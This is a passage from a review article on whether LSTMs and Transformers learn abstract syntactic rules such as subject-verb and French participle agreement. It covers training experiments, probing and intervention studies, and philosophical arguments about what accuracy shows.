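A simpler rule could also produce the high score. The subject of the main verb is always the first noun in these sentences, so a network that made every verb agree with the first noun would get every main verb right. But this rule fails on verbs inside relative clauses, such as *carries* in "The keys that the guard carries gleam". Ahuja and colleagues therefore counted a sentence as correct only if every verb was right. The first-noun rule scored 33 percent on this measure, and the Transformers scored well above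 that.

This rules out the first-noun rule, but not a longer list of positional rules that handles relative clauses separately. The earlier agreement scores are weaker evidence because McCoy and colleagues and Murty and colleagues scored only the main verb, so a model could do well on their agreement tasks by using the first-noun rule.

### Which examples decide the outcome

Which rule a model learns also depends on details of the training data that don't directly favour either rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers with 50 random starting points on several versions of the data. In the question task, they removed the copied statements that had a relative clause between the subject and its verb. None of the 50 runs then learned the hierarchical rule, even when other copied statements remained. Most runs learned it when the only statements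 to copy were ones with such a clause.

In the agreement task, they varied the share of training sentences with such a clause. At 5 percent, most runs scored below chance when a prepositional phrase contained the misleading noun. At 50 percent, most runs succeeded whether the misleading noun was in a phrase or a clause.

With mixed data, identical networks could end up with opposite rules. On sentences that distinguished the rules, some runs settled at 100 percent and others at 0, while the rest swung back and forth during training. All runs stayed perfect on sentences of the training kind, so ordinary test scores did not show the difference. A difference between one LSTM and one Transformer could therefore be due more to the random starting point than to the design.

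Word associations also affect which rule a model learns. In the artificial languages of *Collocational bootstrapping*, all the nouns in each training sentence had the same number, so the subject, first-noun and last-noun rules all fitted. The researchers varied how strongly each verb was tied to particular subjects. A verb's *r*-th most common subject had a probability proportional to 1/*r*^α, so a higher α made the subject easier to predict from the verb. They tested small Transformers on sentences such as "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", where the subject is singular but the first and last nouns are plural.

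1. With a low α, the networks did badly on sentences with misleading nouns. Any noun was about equally likely with any verb, so nothing in the data pointed to the subject.
2. With a high α, the networks learned particular pairs and failed on pairs they had not seen.
3. With α near 1.4, they were almost perfect even on unseen pairs with misleading nouns.

Familiar word pairs helped the networks learn the agreement rule here, although such pairs can also let a model pass an agreement test without learning the rule. Speech to children has an α of about 1.43, but the study cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the match because its sentences were far simpler than real speech.

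### LSTMs and Transformers under the same conditions

Few studies have run these tests on both Transformers and LSTMs trained to predict the next word. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) did so in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, using networks of about 200,000 parameters each and averaging the results of five runs. The table also shows how often each network got the whole output right on sentences like those in its training data.

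| Task | LSTM, whole output | Transformer, whole output | LSTM, hierarchical score | Transformer, hierarchical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 0.3% | 99.9% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
| German questions | 23.4% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 86.8% |
| Agreement (past to present) | 1.0% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Active to passive | 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 52.6% |

Except on German questions, the LSTMs almost never produced a correct sentence, so most of their hierarchical scores are weak evidence of which rule they favoured. DuSell and Cotterell suggest that an LSTM can't copy a sentence accurately because it has to store the whole input in a fixed-size state. That can't be the full explanation, because McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs without attention got 94 percent of such sentences entirely right. The plain present-tense sentences of Ahuja and colleagues require no copying, but their experiment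 included only Transformers.

The Transformer scored 14.5 percent on agreement, so it usually followed the last noun even with next-word training. But DuSell and Cotterell ended training when the networks stopped improving on sentences like those in the training data, and networks often learn the hierarchical rule only later. They also tried Transformers with a built-in stack. The best of these scored 47.6 percent on agreement, slightly less than the share of its answers that followed the last noun.

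The LSTMs had the stronger hierarchical preference on strings of brackets. The networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) could learn either to check that brackets nest properly or to check only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Every LSTM scored above 60 percent on strings where the two rules disagree, so none had settled on counting. About a quarter of the Transformers scored 0, meaning they only counted, and a smaller group scored around 90 percent. The LSTMs were larger this time, with about 250,000 parameters compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the Transformers.

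*How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used a more natural test, with questions from speech to children. Some networks learned to predict the next word before they learned to form questions, which modestly increased hierarchical behaviour in LSTMs and reduced it in Transformers. So the benefit of next-word prediction in the artificial languages may not carry over to real speech, at least when it comes before the task instead of being part of it. The networks' answers also varied considerably with the pair of auxiliaries in the sentence, as one would expect if they had learned something about particular words.

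### The same design with Wikipedia text

Most of these experiments use tiny vocabularies and a few sentence patterns, so their results may not hold for networks trained on ordinary text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary text by using a parser to filter Wikipedia. They removed sentences that could reveal which rule is correct, including every sentence with another noun phrase between a subject and its verb, and sentences with deeply nested clauses. They then trained a small GPT-2 on 50 million words and word pieces of what remained, froze its layers and continued training on more text of the same kind.

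The Transformer scored 56.0 percent on English agreement sentences designed to test attractors, where guessing gives 50, after its first training text was filtered to remove sentences that reveal the right rule. When such sentences made up half of that text, it still scored only 61.5 percent, so filtering can't be the main reason for the low scores. Training an LSTM on the same filtered text would show whether the two designs differ in what they learn without those examples, but Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only the Transformer.

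## Evidence from inside the networks

Training experiments show which rule a network's answers follow, but networks can reach the same answers by different computations. Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a sentence.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers train a probe to predict a property of a sentence, such as whether its subject is plural, from a network's activations. They then test the probe on activations from new sentences. If it predicts accurately, the activations contain information about that property.

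A probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses the information. A network could keep the plural number of *keys* in its activations until the end of the sentence and still make the verb agree with the last noun before it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) adds that a probe may learn the task itself from its training examples, in which case its success is only weak evidence about the network.

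An intervention tests whether the network uses a particular component. Researchers can set a unit to zero (ablation), give it the value it had on another sentence (patching), or stop a Transformer from attending to a word (masking). If setting a unit to zero makes the network prefer *is* to *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", that unit contributes to the choice of verb. But removing any part of a network may do general damage, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing random units. An intervention also doesn't identify the rule behind the choice, because a unit that stores whether the last noun is singular or plural affects the verb too.

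### Where the French Transformer stores number

In their 2023 follow-up, Li and colleagues probed the Transformer on both object-participle and subject-verb agreement in French. They took each word's vector from the last layer and trained separate probes for each part of speech in each part of the sentence. The probes had to predict whether the participle or verb was singular or plural.

| Part of the sentence | Probe accuracy, participle agreement | Probe accuracy, subject-verb agreement |
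|---|---|---|
| Before the noun | 58.6% | 59.5% |
| Between the noun and the participle or verb | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| After the participle or verb | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The low scores before the noun are expected, because the Transformer reads from left to right and hasn't yet reached the noun. Grammatical number is easy to predict from the words between the noun and the participle or verb, and harder again once the participle or verb has appeared.

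Li and colleagues also probed each position in sentences of one pattern, such as *bureaux en métal qu'il a trouvés* ("metal desks that he has found"). Here the singular noun *métal* is an attractor between the plural *bureaux* and the participle. The probes were almost perfect at every word from the first noun to the participle, even with an attractor. Accuracy fell quickly afterwards, especially with an attractor. The results for the two agreements were nearly the same, so the probes gave no evidence that the Transformer handles them differently.

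These probes read only the last layer, which limits what they can show. In a Transformer, a word's last-layer vector is used only to predict the next word, and no later word can attend to it. So when a probe finds the plural at *métal* in the last layer, the network can't be using that vector to choose *trouvés* several words later. The network may hold the same information in earlier layers, where later words can attend to it.

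### Hiding words from the Transformer

To find out which words the Transformer uses to predict the participle or verb, Li and colleagues set the attention weights on some words to zero for that prediction and left the rest of the computation unchanged. These words could still affect the prediction indirectly, because the Transformer had already used them to compute its representations of other words.

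The table shows accuracy in percent. "Noun" means the noun that determines the agreement, together with its articles and adjectives. Group 1 contains the sentences in which only one of the five heuristics gives the right form, and group 0 contains those in which none does.

| Hidden words | Participle, all sentences | Participle, group 1 | Participle, group 0 | Verb, all sentences | Verb, group 1 | Verb, group 0 |
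|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 98.9 | 96.8 | 94.1 |
| Noun | 71.4 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.9 |
| *que* | 78.8 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 96.7 | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| Noun and *que* | 66.9 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 67.7 | 63.8 |
| All other words in between | 87.1 | 67.9 | 63.0 | 82.0 | 51.4 | 51.0 |

Hiding *que* cut participle accuracy in group 1 by almost 45 points but lowered subject-verb accuracy by at most 6.2 points in any group. Hiding the words between noun and verb hurt subject-verb agreement in the hard groups most and participle agreement much less.

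Li and colleagues infer that the Transformer uses two mechanisms, and that these match linguists' analyses. In those analyses, the participle agrees with the noun through *que*, whereas the main verb agrees directly with its subject. The Transformer relies on *que* for participle agreement even though it was trained without grammatical annotation.

### What else could explain the difference

A set of word-order rules could produce the same result. Without *que*, *le directeur a accepté* ("the director has accepted") is a clause whose participle correctly takes the default singular form, so any strategy that gets participles right, abstract or not, must use *que*. The heuristic "agree with the noun before *que*" fails in group 0, but a more specific one, such as "skip a noun that follows *de*", would also depend on *que*. The main verb agrees with its subject with or without a relative clause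 between them. The masking results show that the Transformer treats the two agreements differently, as the grammar requires, but they do not show that it represents *que* as an object.

Accuracy fell far below 50 percent in the hard groups because the Transformer evidently defaulted to the singular in most sentences. With both the noun and *que* hidden, it scored 66.9 percent on participles, close to the 65 percent that comes from always choosing the singular. It scored 92.5 percent in group 5, where 94 percent of the participles are singular, and 10.0 percent in group 0, where only 1 percent are. The low scores in the hard groups therefore show that the model lost information about the object, not that it favored a misleading noun. Li and colleagues report that plural participles account for most of the errors, but that the contrast between the two agreements remains.

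Hiding *que* may also disrupt the prediction of the participle itself, not just its number. In one example, *Les cadeaux que le directeur a acceptés* ("The gifts that the director has accepted"), the Transformer gave the plural a log probability of −5.9 and the singular −8.3 (values closer to zero mean higher probability). With *que* hidden, these fell to −13.7 and −11.9. The singular became the more likely form, but both forms became much less likely than before. The network was never trained to make predictions with a word hidden from its attention.

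The Transformer also gets more practice with subject-verb agreement, which occurs in almost every training sentence. It may therefore have learned several ways to get the subject's number to the verb, in which case hiding one word would do little harm. Even with both the noun and *que* hidden, it chose the right verb in 63.8 percent of group 0, where always choosing the singular would score 4 percent. The plural must have reached the verb through the other words. Li and colleagues suggest that the network also uses these words to detect where the relative clause ends, but they say this needs further experiments.

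Their follow-up did not probe or intervene on the French LSTM, so the internal evidence can't show whether the LSTM lacked the link through *que* or had a weaker one.

### Units that carry number in an LSTM

The most detailed internal study of an LSTM is by Lakretz and colleagues (2019), who examined the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They found the two number units described earlier, one for singular subjects and one for plural, by setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measuring agreement accuracy. Only zeroing one of these two units reduced accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences.

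| Sentence type | Whole network | Singular unit off | Plural unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | 54.2% | Little change |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | Little change | 48.0% |
| "The boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2% | 54.0% | Little change |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2% | Little change | 63.7% |

Removing any single unit made no difference on sentences such as "The boy greets", where the units that track the most recent noun can supply the number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on all the units except the two that carry the subject's number over longer distances. It identified the subject's number at first, but gave the second noun's number once that noun appeared.

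The two units that track the subject's number almost always held the correct value, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that units that track the most recent noun sometimes interfere. If so, some of the LSTM's errors come from a conflict between these two mechanisms.

A unit that stores the subject's number needs some signal of when to start and stop. To look for that signal, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on the network's units to predict how many phrases were still open at each word, using sentences in which this count was largely independent of the word's position. The regression did well on new sentences (R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and relied heavily on a small set of units. Switching off that set reduced accuracy on sentences with a noun between the subject and verb more than switching off random sets of the same size, although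 one result was only marginally significant.

One of these units, number 1150, was active from the subject to its verb, and its activity dropped right after. This held even when a relative clause, or two other nouns and verbs, came before the main verb. Its unusually strong connections to the two number units pushed their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, the settings an LSTM needs to carry the grammatical number of *keys* past *cabinet*.

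The connections are good evidence that structure affects what the LSTM remembers. But when Lakretz and colleagues switched off single units, removing unit 1150 did not have an unusually large effect, so other units must be able to do part of its work. Their constructed test sentences also did not include agreement across relative clauses, so it is unclear how well the mechanism works there. The LSTM's errors on long nested sentences in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* suggest that the mechanism's capacity is also limited.

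### Which words the LSTM relies on

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, studied the same English LSTM by a different method. Attribution divides a network's output among the words it has read, according to how much each contributed. Hao started from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and worked backwards through the network, dividing the score at each step by the formula

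relevance of an input = relevance of the output × (contribution of that input ÷ sum of all contributions)

If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. At the end, every word has a relevance score, and the subject's score should be large if the network relies on the subject.

In most sentence types, the subject received more relevance than the other noun when the LSTM chose the right verb. When it chose the wrong one, the two nouns' relevance scores were closer. Across sentence types, the LSTM was more accurate where the subject was more often the most relevant word (a correlation of 0.65). The table shows three sentence types, using the versions of the relative clauses that include *that*.

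| What separates subject and verb | Accuracy | Subject is the most relevant word | Other noun is the most relevant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs") | 84% | 32% | 28% |
| Subject relative clause ("The customer that hates the dancer laughs") | 87% | 46% | 21% |
| Object relative clause ("The officers that the parents hate laugh") | 69% | 16% | 22% |

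The object relative clause is the exception. The LSTM scored 69 percent with *that* and 57 percent without it, where guessing gives 50 percent, and the other noun had more relevance than the subject even when the LSTM answered correctly. Hao concludes that this LSTM can't handle the construction and that its small advantage over chance comes from spurious cues, but that its success in the other constructions does depend on identifying the subject.

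Some of the results count against that second conclusion. When Hao capitalised the first word of each sentence, accuracy across prepositional phrases rose from 65 to 84 percent. Hao suggests that *The*, which occurs almost only at the start of a sentence, helps the network tell which noun is likely to be the subject. That cue comes from position rather than structure. Attribution doesn't change the network, so it can't confirm that changing the subject would change the verb.

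The conclusion about object relative clauses may be too strong for LSTMs in general. Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues tested an LSTM with the same design and training data on a slightly different version of the sentences, and it scored 77 percent with *that* and 70 percent without it. The French LSTM scored 94.3 percent on subject-verb agreement across object relatives, and 74.7 percent on the sentences where all five heuristics fail. French never drops *que*, which may make the start of the clause easier to recognise.

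Together, the two English studies are hard to reconcile with the claim that LSTMs lack any abstract agreement rule. An LSTM can carry the subject's number past an attractor, and a unit that tracks the sentence's structure helps preserve it. The studies are compatible with a narrower claim, that the LSTM's rule works for only some constructions and competes with the last-noun rule in the same network. Neither study examined the French participle. A search for units that carry the object's number to the participle would show whether the LSTM failed to learn that agreement or learned it but often lost the number before the participle.

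### Number signals in Transformers

Transformers also seem to handle near and distant subjects differently. Finlayson and colleagues changed one neuron at a time in several sizes of GPT-2 and in two other Transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The mother behind the cars" and computed *y*, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one.
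2. They set one neuron to the value it takes when the subject is *mothers*, leaving the prompt unchanged.
3. They computed *y* again and measured the neuron's effect as (new *y* ÷ old *y*) − 1. If *y* rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is 2.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell to zero. XLNet, which sees its training text in many different word orders, showed only the second pattern. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero after the first layer, so the patterns come from training.

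Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as separate mechanisms and compare them with those that Lakretz and colleagues found in the LSTM. A simpler explanation is that a single rule could produce both patterns in GPT-2. The model predicts a verb from the vector of the word just before it. When that word is the subject, its vector already contains the subject's number, but when another word intervenes, attention has to move the number from the subject to that word's vector.

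The neurons with the largest effects overlapped more between similar constructions than between different ones, as one would expect if several constructions shared an abstract rule. But the overlap was partial, and in Transformer-XL it sometimes depended more on whether the attractor was singular or plural than on the kind of phrase that contained the attractor.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced the number signal further in Google's Transformer Gemma 2B. One attention head in layer 13 adds the subject's number to the vector from which the model predicts the verb. The signal lies along a single direction, with singular at one end and plural at the other, and a few neurons in later layers respond to it. One of these neurons makes *are* and *were* more likely when its value is positive, and *is* and *was* more likely when its value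 is negative.

Adding the signal's direction, found in English sentences, to the head's output on Spanish sentences switched the model from singular to plural Spanish verbs. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, and the other words the model considered likely hardly changed. Two other Gemma models had a similar head, though in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the number of the Spanish verb only for plural subjects.

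The head in layer 13 spreads its attention over much of the sentence rather than focusing mainly on the subject. By the middle layers, the word *that* and the verb after it have already picked up the subject's number. This fits the French masking result, in which hiding the words between subject and verb did more harm than hiding the subject. It also limits what the finding shows about grammar, since a model that followed the last-noun rule would need a number signal too. The experiment did not settle the important question of how the signal comes to hold the number of the right noun.

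Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared attention heads across 29 languages and five families of Transformers. Languages whose verbs change with the subject shared more of the important heads than languages whose verbs don't. English was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. The models had to supply the form of a verb directly after its subject pronoun, so no other noun could interfere.

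### Units shared by several kinds of agreement

If a network has a general representation of agreement, it should use the same parts to match a verb with its subject, *these* with a plural noun, and *themselves* with *girls*. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven Transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using all 67 categories of BLiMP. For each category, they selected the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

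The units identified from different halves of the same category overlapped by 63 to 95 percent. Switching off a category's units lowered accuracy on that category by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Gemma.

Agreement stood out from most other kinds of grammar. Units for one type of agreement overlapped more with units for another type (15 to 23 percent) than with units for other grammatical topics (6 to 8 percent). Agreement units in Russian and Chinese also tended to overlap. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

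When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others that left the sentence grammatical, 13.33 percent of the units that responded were also agreement units, only slightly below the lowest overlap between types of agreement. They measured activations at the end of each sentence, after the model had read the wrong form, so the shared units may partly respond to an error instead of helping to choose the form. They describe their analyses as mainly correlational. They switched off the units for each category separately and did not test whether the shared units matter for several kinds of agreement.

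French participle agreement depends on the link between *que* and the gap after the participle, so any mechanism that models share across constructions with such gaps is also relevant. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched the attention heads of English Transformers on seven constructions with gaps, including questions and relative clauses. A few heads in the early to middle layers mattered in all seven. There was no such shared mechanism for words such as *any* and *ever*, which need a negative or similar context. Amplifying the heads that mattered improved the models' accuracy on grammar tests.

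Kumon and Yanaka also followed one family of models through training. The effects for embedded questions were near their final level after 4,000 steps, while those for a construction about fifteen times rarer were still below theirs after 10,000. A rare construction can thus end up with the same mechanism as a common one, but later. The French LSTM may have needed more examples of the participle construction to develop a shared mechanism, though they tested only Transformers.

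### How much internal evidence can support

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words from the activations of 32 Transformers. No probe's results predicted the networks' overall accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests, or their accuracy on subject-verb agreement. If probes measured the grammar that a network uses, networks with better probe results should do better on such tests.

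They also checked single sentence pairs from the hardest agreement tests, recording whether the probe found the link between the subject and its verb and whether the model preferred the right form. The two results matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time. The one reliable correlation for the probes was on words like *themselves*, but a control probe trained on word meaning also correlated with a grammar category, so they treat that result as probably spurious. Their findings don't directly contradict Li and colleagues, whose French probes recovered number rather than links between words. They do show that a network can contain grammatical information without a corresponding gain in accuracy.

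When interventions find different parts of a network in two experiments, that doesn't establish two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched five models for the smaller set of connections, called a circuit, that each needs for subject-verb agreement. It repeated the search with nouns of different frequencies and on new samples, and found 75 circuits. These kept between 89.5 and 93.8 percent of the full model's accuracy on average, but they differed from each other. Circuits for different noun frequencies differed about as much as circuits from repeated samples. The same caution applies to the contrast between near and distant subjects in GPT-2.

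Published findings are also mostly positive. *The Grammar of Transformers*, the review of 337 studies mentioned earlier, reports that 85 percent of probing-based studies recovered grammatical information and 79 percent of those that examined internal mechanisms found clear support for grammatical knowledge. It warns that journals and conferences may favour such results. Only 19 percent of the studies used interventions, 69 percent covered only English, and 58 percent of the results came from BERT and its variants.

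The review excludes LSTMs by design, and none of the experiments in this section included the same internal test on both kinds of network. Masking attention has no direct equivalent in an LSTM, but activation patching works in both. Researchers could replace the activations at *offres* with those at *offre*, run the French LSTM and the French Transformer on the rest of the sentence, and compare how often the participle changes from *acceptées* to *acceptée*.

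## Whether accuracy can show what a network represents

Li and colleagues never looked inside their French LSTM, so their conclusion about the two kinds of network depends on accuracy. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only a network with an abstract representation of the grammar can get certain hard sentences right.
2. Transformers get those sentences right.
3. LSTMs do not.
4. Therefore Transformers have an abstract representation of the grammar, and LSTMs lack one.

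If the premises are true, the conclusion about Transformers follows, but the one about LSTMs doesn't. Only people who know French can follow a lecture in French, but a French speaker in a noisy hall may still be unable to follow it. Concluding that LSTMs lack the representation also requires assuming that any network that had it would succeed on these sentences.

Under the premises, a network also either succeeds or fails, but accuracy is a matter of degree. On the hardest participle sentences, the Transformer scored 76.1 percent and the LSTM 40.2. Discussing scores like these in *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) ask whether 0.5 means the glass is half full or half empty, and they stress the need for informative baselines. The LSTM did worse than guessing but far better than the listed heuristics alone, which would score 0.

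If 76 percent accuracy is enough to show that the Transformer has the rule for participles, then the LSTM's 74.7 percent on the hardest subject-verb sentences should be enough to show that it has the rule for subjects. The LSTM could still lack the participle rule, but that would be a gap in one rare construction, not in abstract syntax in general.

### Rules that no test has excluded

The premise that a network needs an abstract representation to answer accurately is the hardest to defend, because some rule other than the grammar can pass any finite test. A list of the right answers to the 987 hardest participle sentences would score 100 percent on them. Neither network could have learned such a list, since they trained on Wikipedia and the test sentences came from books. But a network that matched the participle to its object up to fourteen words away, and to the last noun beyond that,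 would give the same answers as the grammar on any test with no longer distances. The evidence would then fit more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

Sorting sentences by heuristics removes only the rivals on the list, as Li and colleagues' fifth heuristic showed.

The usual reply is that evidence can still accumulate. A believer in heuristics can add a special case after every new result, but the theory becomes more contrived each time, and at some point the simple rule is the better bet. Probability theory makes this more precise:

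new odds = old odds × P(result | subject rule) ÷ P(result | heuristics)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially thinks a network is ten times as likely to use heuristics as the subject rule. Researchers then run three new kinds of test. On each, a network with the rule would have a 0.9 probability of doing well, and a network with heuristics would have a 0.3 probability. If the network does well on all three, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 3, so together they raise those odds from 1:10 to 2.7:1. Adding a special case afterwards makes the heuristics fit the results, but the longer list of heuristics was one of many possible lists, so it should have started with a lower probability.

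This reply works only if the tests differ in kind and the special case is contrived. A single special case may be enough to pass three tests of the same relative clause, so multiplying by 3 for each test would count the same evidence three times. The rule "agree with the noun before *que*" isn't contrived, since it nearly describes where French puts the object.

The alternative to the general rule also has to be contrived for the network, not just awkward for a linguist to write down. A network with 126.7 million parameters may be able to store many special cases easily. Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of grammars suggests that whether the general rule is favoured over special cases depends on the training text, because the subject rule came out ahead only on the more varied of their two sets of sentences. Wikipedia is far more varied than either set, which should favour the general rule.

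The reply is somewhat convincing for French participles. The fifth heuristic made the hardest group much smaller, yet the Transformer's accuracy on the remaining sentences hardly changed, and replacing the content words with random ones lowered it only slightly. A defender of heuristics has to add something to the account to explain each of these results. The reply is less convincing for long nested sentences. When the nearby nouns were misleading, GPT-2 got the inner verb wrong more often than not, as heuristics would predict with no additions, and Transformers have done better mainly when example sentences came before the test sentence.

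More accuracy results also can't distinguish a rule that works at any depth of nesting from one that stops working at some depth. We should expect such a limit in a network with a fixed number of layers or a state of fixed size. At most, test results can support a rule that holds over the range tested.

*The Grammar of Transformers* concludes from 337 studies taken together that Transformers encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge, but notes that the detailed mechanisms remain unclear. This is weaker than claiming that Transformers have the rules of the grammar.

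Even a perfect agreement score would cover only a small part of syntax. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish syntactic structure from its coding properties, the devices that languages use to mark it. English mostly shows who chased whom by word order, as in "the dog chased the cat from the room", while Finnish uses noun endings, as in *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*. Agreement is another such device, and in English it is usually a choice between two verb forms. High accuracy on agreement therefore shows only that a network is sensitive to one device, and a network with low accuracy may still have learned the structure from others. Similarly, an English speaker can work out who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog" from the verb's ending, although the word order is wrong.

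### What failure shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the linguists' distinction between competence and performance to machines, mainly to image recognition, and borrows examples from psychology. Babies, for example, seem to know something about gravity, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

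Knowledge and behaviour can come apart in both directions:

| | The network picks the right form | The network picks the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| It has the rule | The rule determines the choice | Something interferes, as may happen when an LSTM's number units hold the right value but other units outweigh them |
| It lacks the rule | A heuristic happens to work, as the noun before *que* does in 95.7 percent of the French participle sentences | A heuristic fails |

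Accuracy tells the columns apart, but the argument needs to tell the rows apart.

The French LSTM's errors on participles may have causes other than a missing rule, such as its smaller size or the rarity of the construction. Firestone advises changing the test so that such limits no longer matter, then checking whether the failure persists. For example, image-recognition networks tend to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. The networks learned to use shape when researchers trained them on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the answer, so the difference was less deep than it looked. The equivalent for the French LSTM would be to train it on text with many more participle sentences.

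Sometimes a failure persists after researchers remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and then it is evidence that the ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never acquired the syntax. Firestone's example from machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone considered other explanations, such as blurred human vision or differences in the answers available to people and networks, and concluded that the difference was probably real.

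The evidence on LSTMs falls between these cases. Van Schijndel and colleagues gave English LSTMs more units and more text, and accuracy on relative clauses without *that* still levelled off at around 70 percent, which resembles the chimpanzee's failure. But the French LSTM chose the right main verb after a relative clause 94.3 percent of the time, so the architecture can handle at least some version of the problem.

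A claim about what LSTMs can learn needs much more evidence than a claim about what one LSTM did learn. Kulmizev and Nivre point out that one positive result, correctly interpreted, shows that a kind of network can learn something, but no number of negative results shows that it can't. Their example is the LSTM, which seemed unable to learn agreement from next-word prediction in 2016 but did so in 2018. Li and colleagues also infer inability from negative results when they write that the LSTM is unable to capture certain syntactic information.

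A fair comparison must also make the same allowances for both networks. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes a bias called anthropofabulation, the tendency to judge animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In grammar tests, according to Millière, this would mean dismissing people's errors as slips of performance while treating a model's errors as gaps in its knowledge. The same bias can affect a comparison of two networks. Researchers have excused Transformers' errors on nested sentences by pointing out that the models received no instructions or examples. Nobody seems to have given an LSTM instructions or examples before concluding that it lacks the rule.

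But if every error can count as a slip, no result could ever show that a rule is missing. People's slips often come from temporary conditions such as distraction, which an experimenter can remove, whereas a trained network computes the same probabilities whenever it is given the same words. Millière suggests that the closer equivalents in a network might be several circuits competing to determine the answer, or a state that normally holds the right value holding the wrong one, so that correcting the value corrects the answer. Anyone who says that an LSTM knows a rule but fails to apply it should be able to show something like this.

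### What success shows

Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, argues in the opposite direction from Firestone that a machine may behave as people do but have quite different knowledge. He imagines that GPT-3, a large Transformer from 2020, had learned a function that produces every acceptable English sentence and no unacceptable ones. Linguists want to find the system that people actually use, which builds structures in the mind. Many functions could produce the same sentences, so GPT-3's success would not show which one it had learned. Dupre borrows an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of a language to bushes clipped into the shape of elephants, with the same outline but different branches inside.

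Besides arguing from underdetermination, Dupre thinks there is positive reason to expect a network to find a different rule, because on the mainstream generative view a sentence as spoken leaves out much of its structure. On that view, "The team that the millionaire bought lost" contains *the team* twice, once where people pronounce it and once, silently, as the object of *bought*. The training text contains it only once, and the easiest way to reproduce the text may not involve a silent copy. The same kind of analysis would put a silent copy of *les offres* in *Les offres que le directeur a acceptées*. A Transformer could then make every participle agree correctly and still lack the structure that the theory describes.

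Dupre makes his conclusion conditional on mainstream generative grammar. Linguists of other schools think that grammar stays much closer to what people say and write. If they are right, text is a good guide to grammar. Millière adds that generative linguists justify the wide gap between competence and performance partly by claiming that nobody could learn a grammar from exposure alone, a claim he thinks the success of language models weakens. Baroni (2021) proposes treating networks as theories that make explicit predictions about which sentences people will accept. Researchers could then compare networks with linguists' theories by how well each predicts those judgments, although this would not distinguish two theories that make identical predictions.

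The most important reply for comparing Transformers and LSTMs is that an abstract rule need not be the one people use. A network could match verbs to subjects, whatever the words and the distance between them, by a computation that no linguist would recognise. Lappin accepts that large models outdo people on agreement, for example, and still concludes that they represent language in a strikingly different way from how people do. Dupre's argument weakens the claim that Transformers have learned the grammar linguists describe, but it does not show that they lack an abstract rule, and it applies equally to the LSTM's success on subject-verb agreement.

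### What it takes to represent something

The accuracy argument draws a conclusion about what a network represents, and researchers use "represent" in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, a network represents a rule if it reliably behaves as the rule requires, including on new and misleading sentences. In a stronger sense, it must also have an internal state from which a probe can read the relevant information. In the strongest sense, that state must also affect what the network does.

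Millière draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea for a version of the strongest sense. A pattern of activity represents a feature, such as a plural subject, if it meets three conditions:

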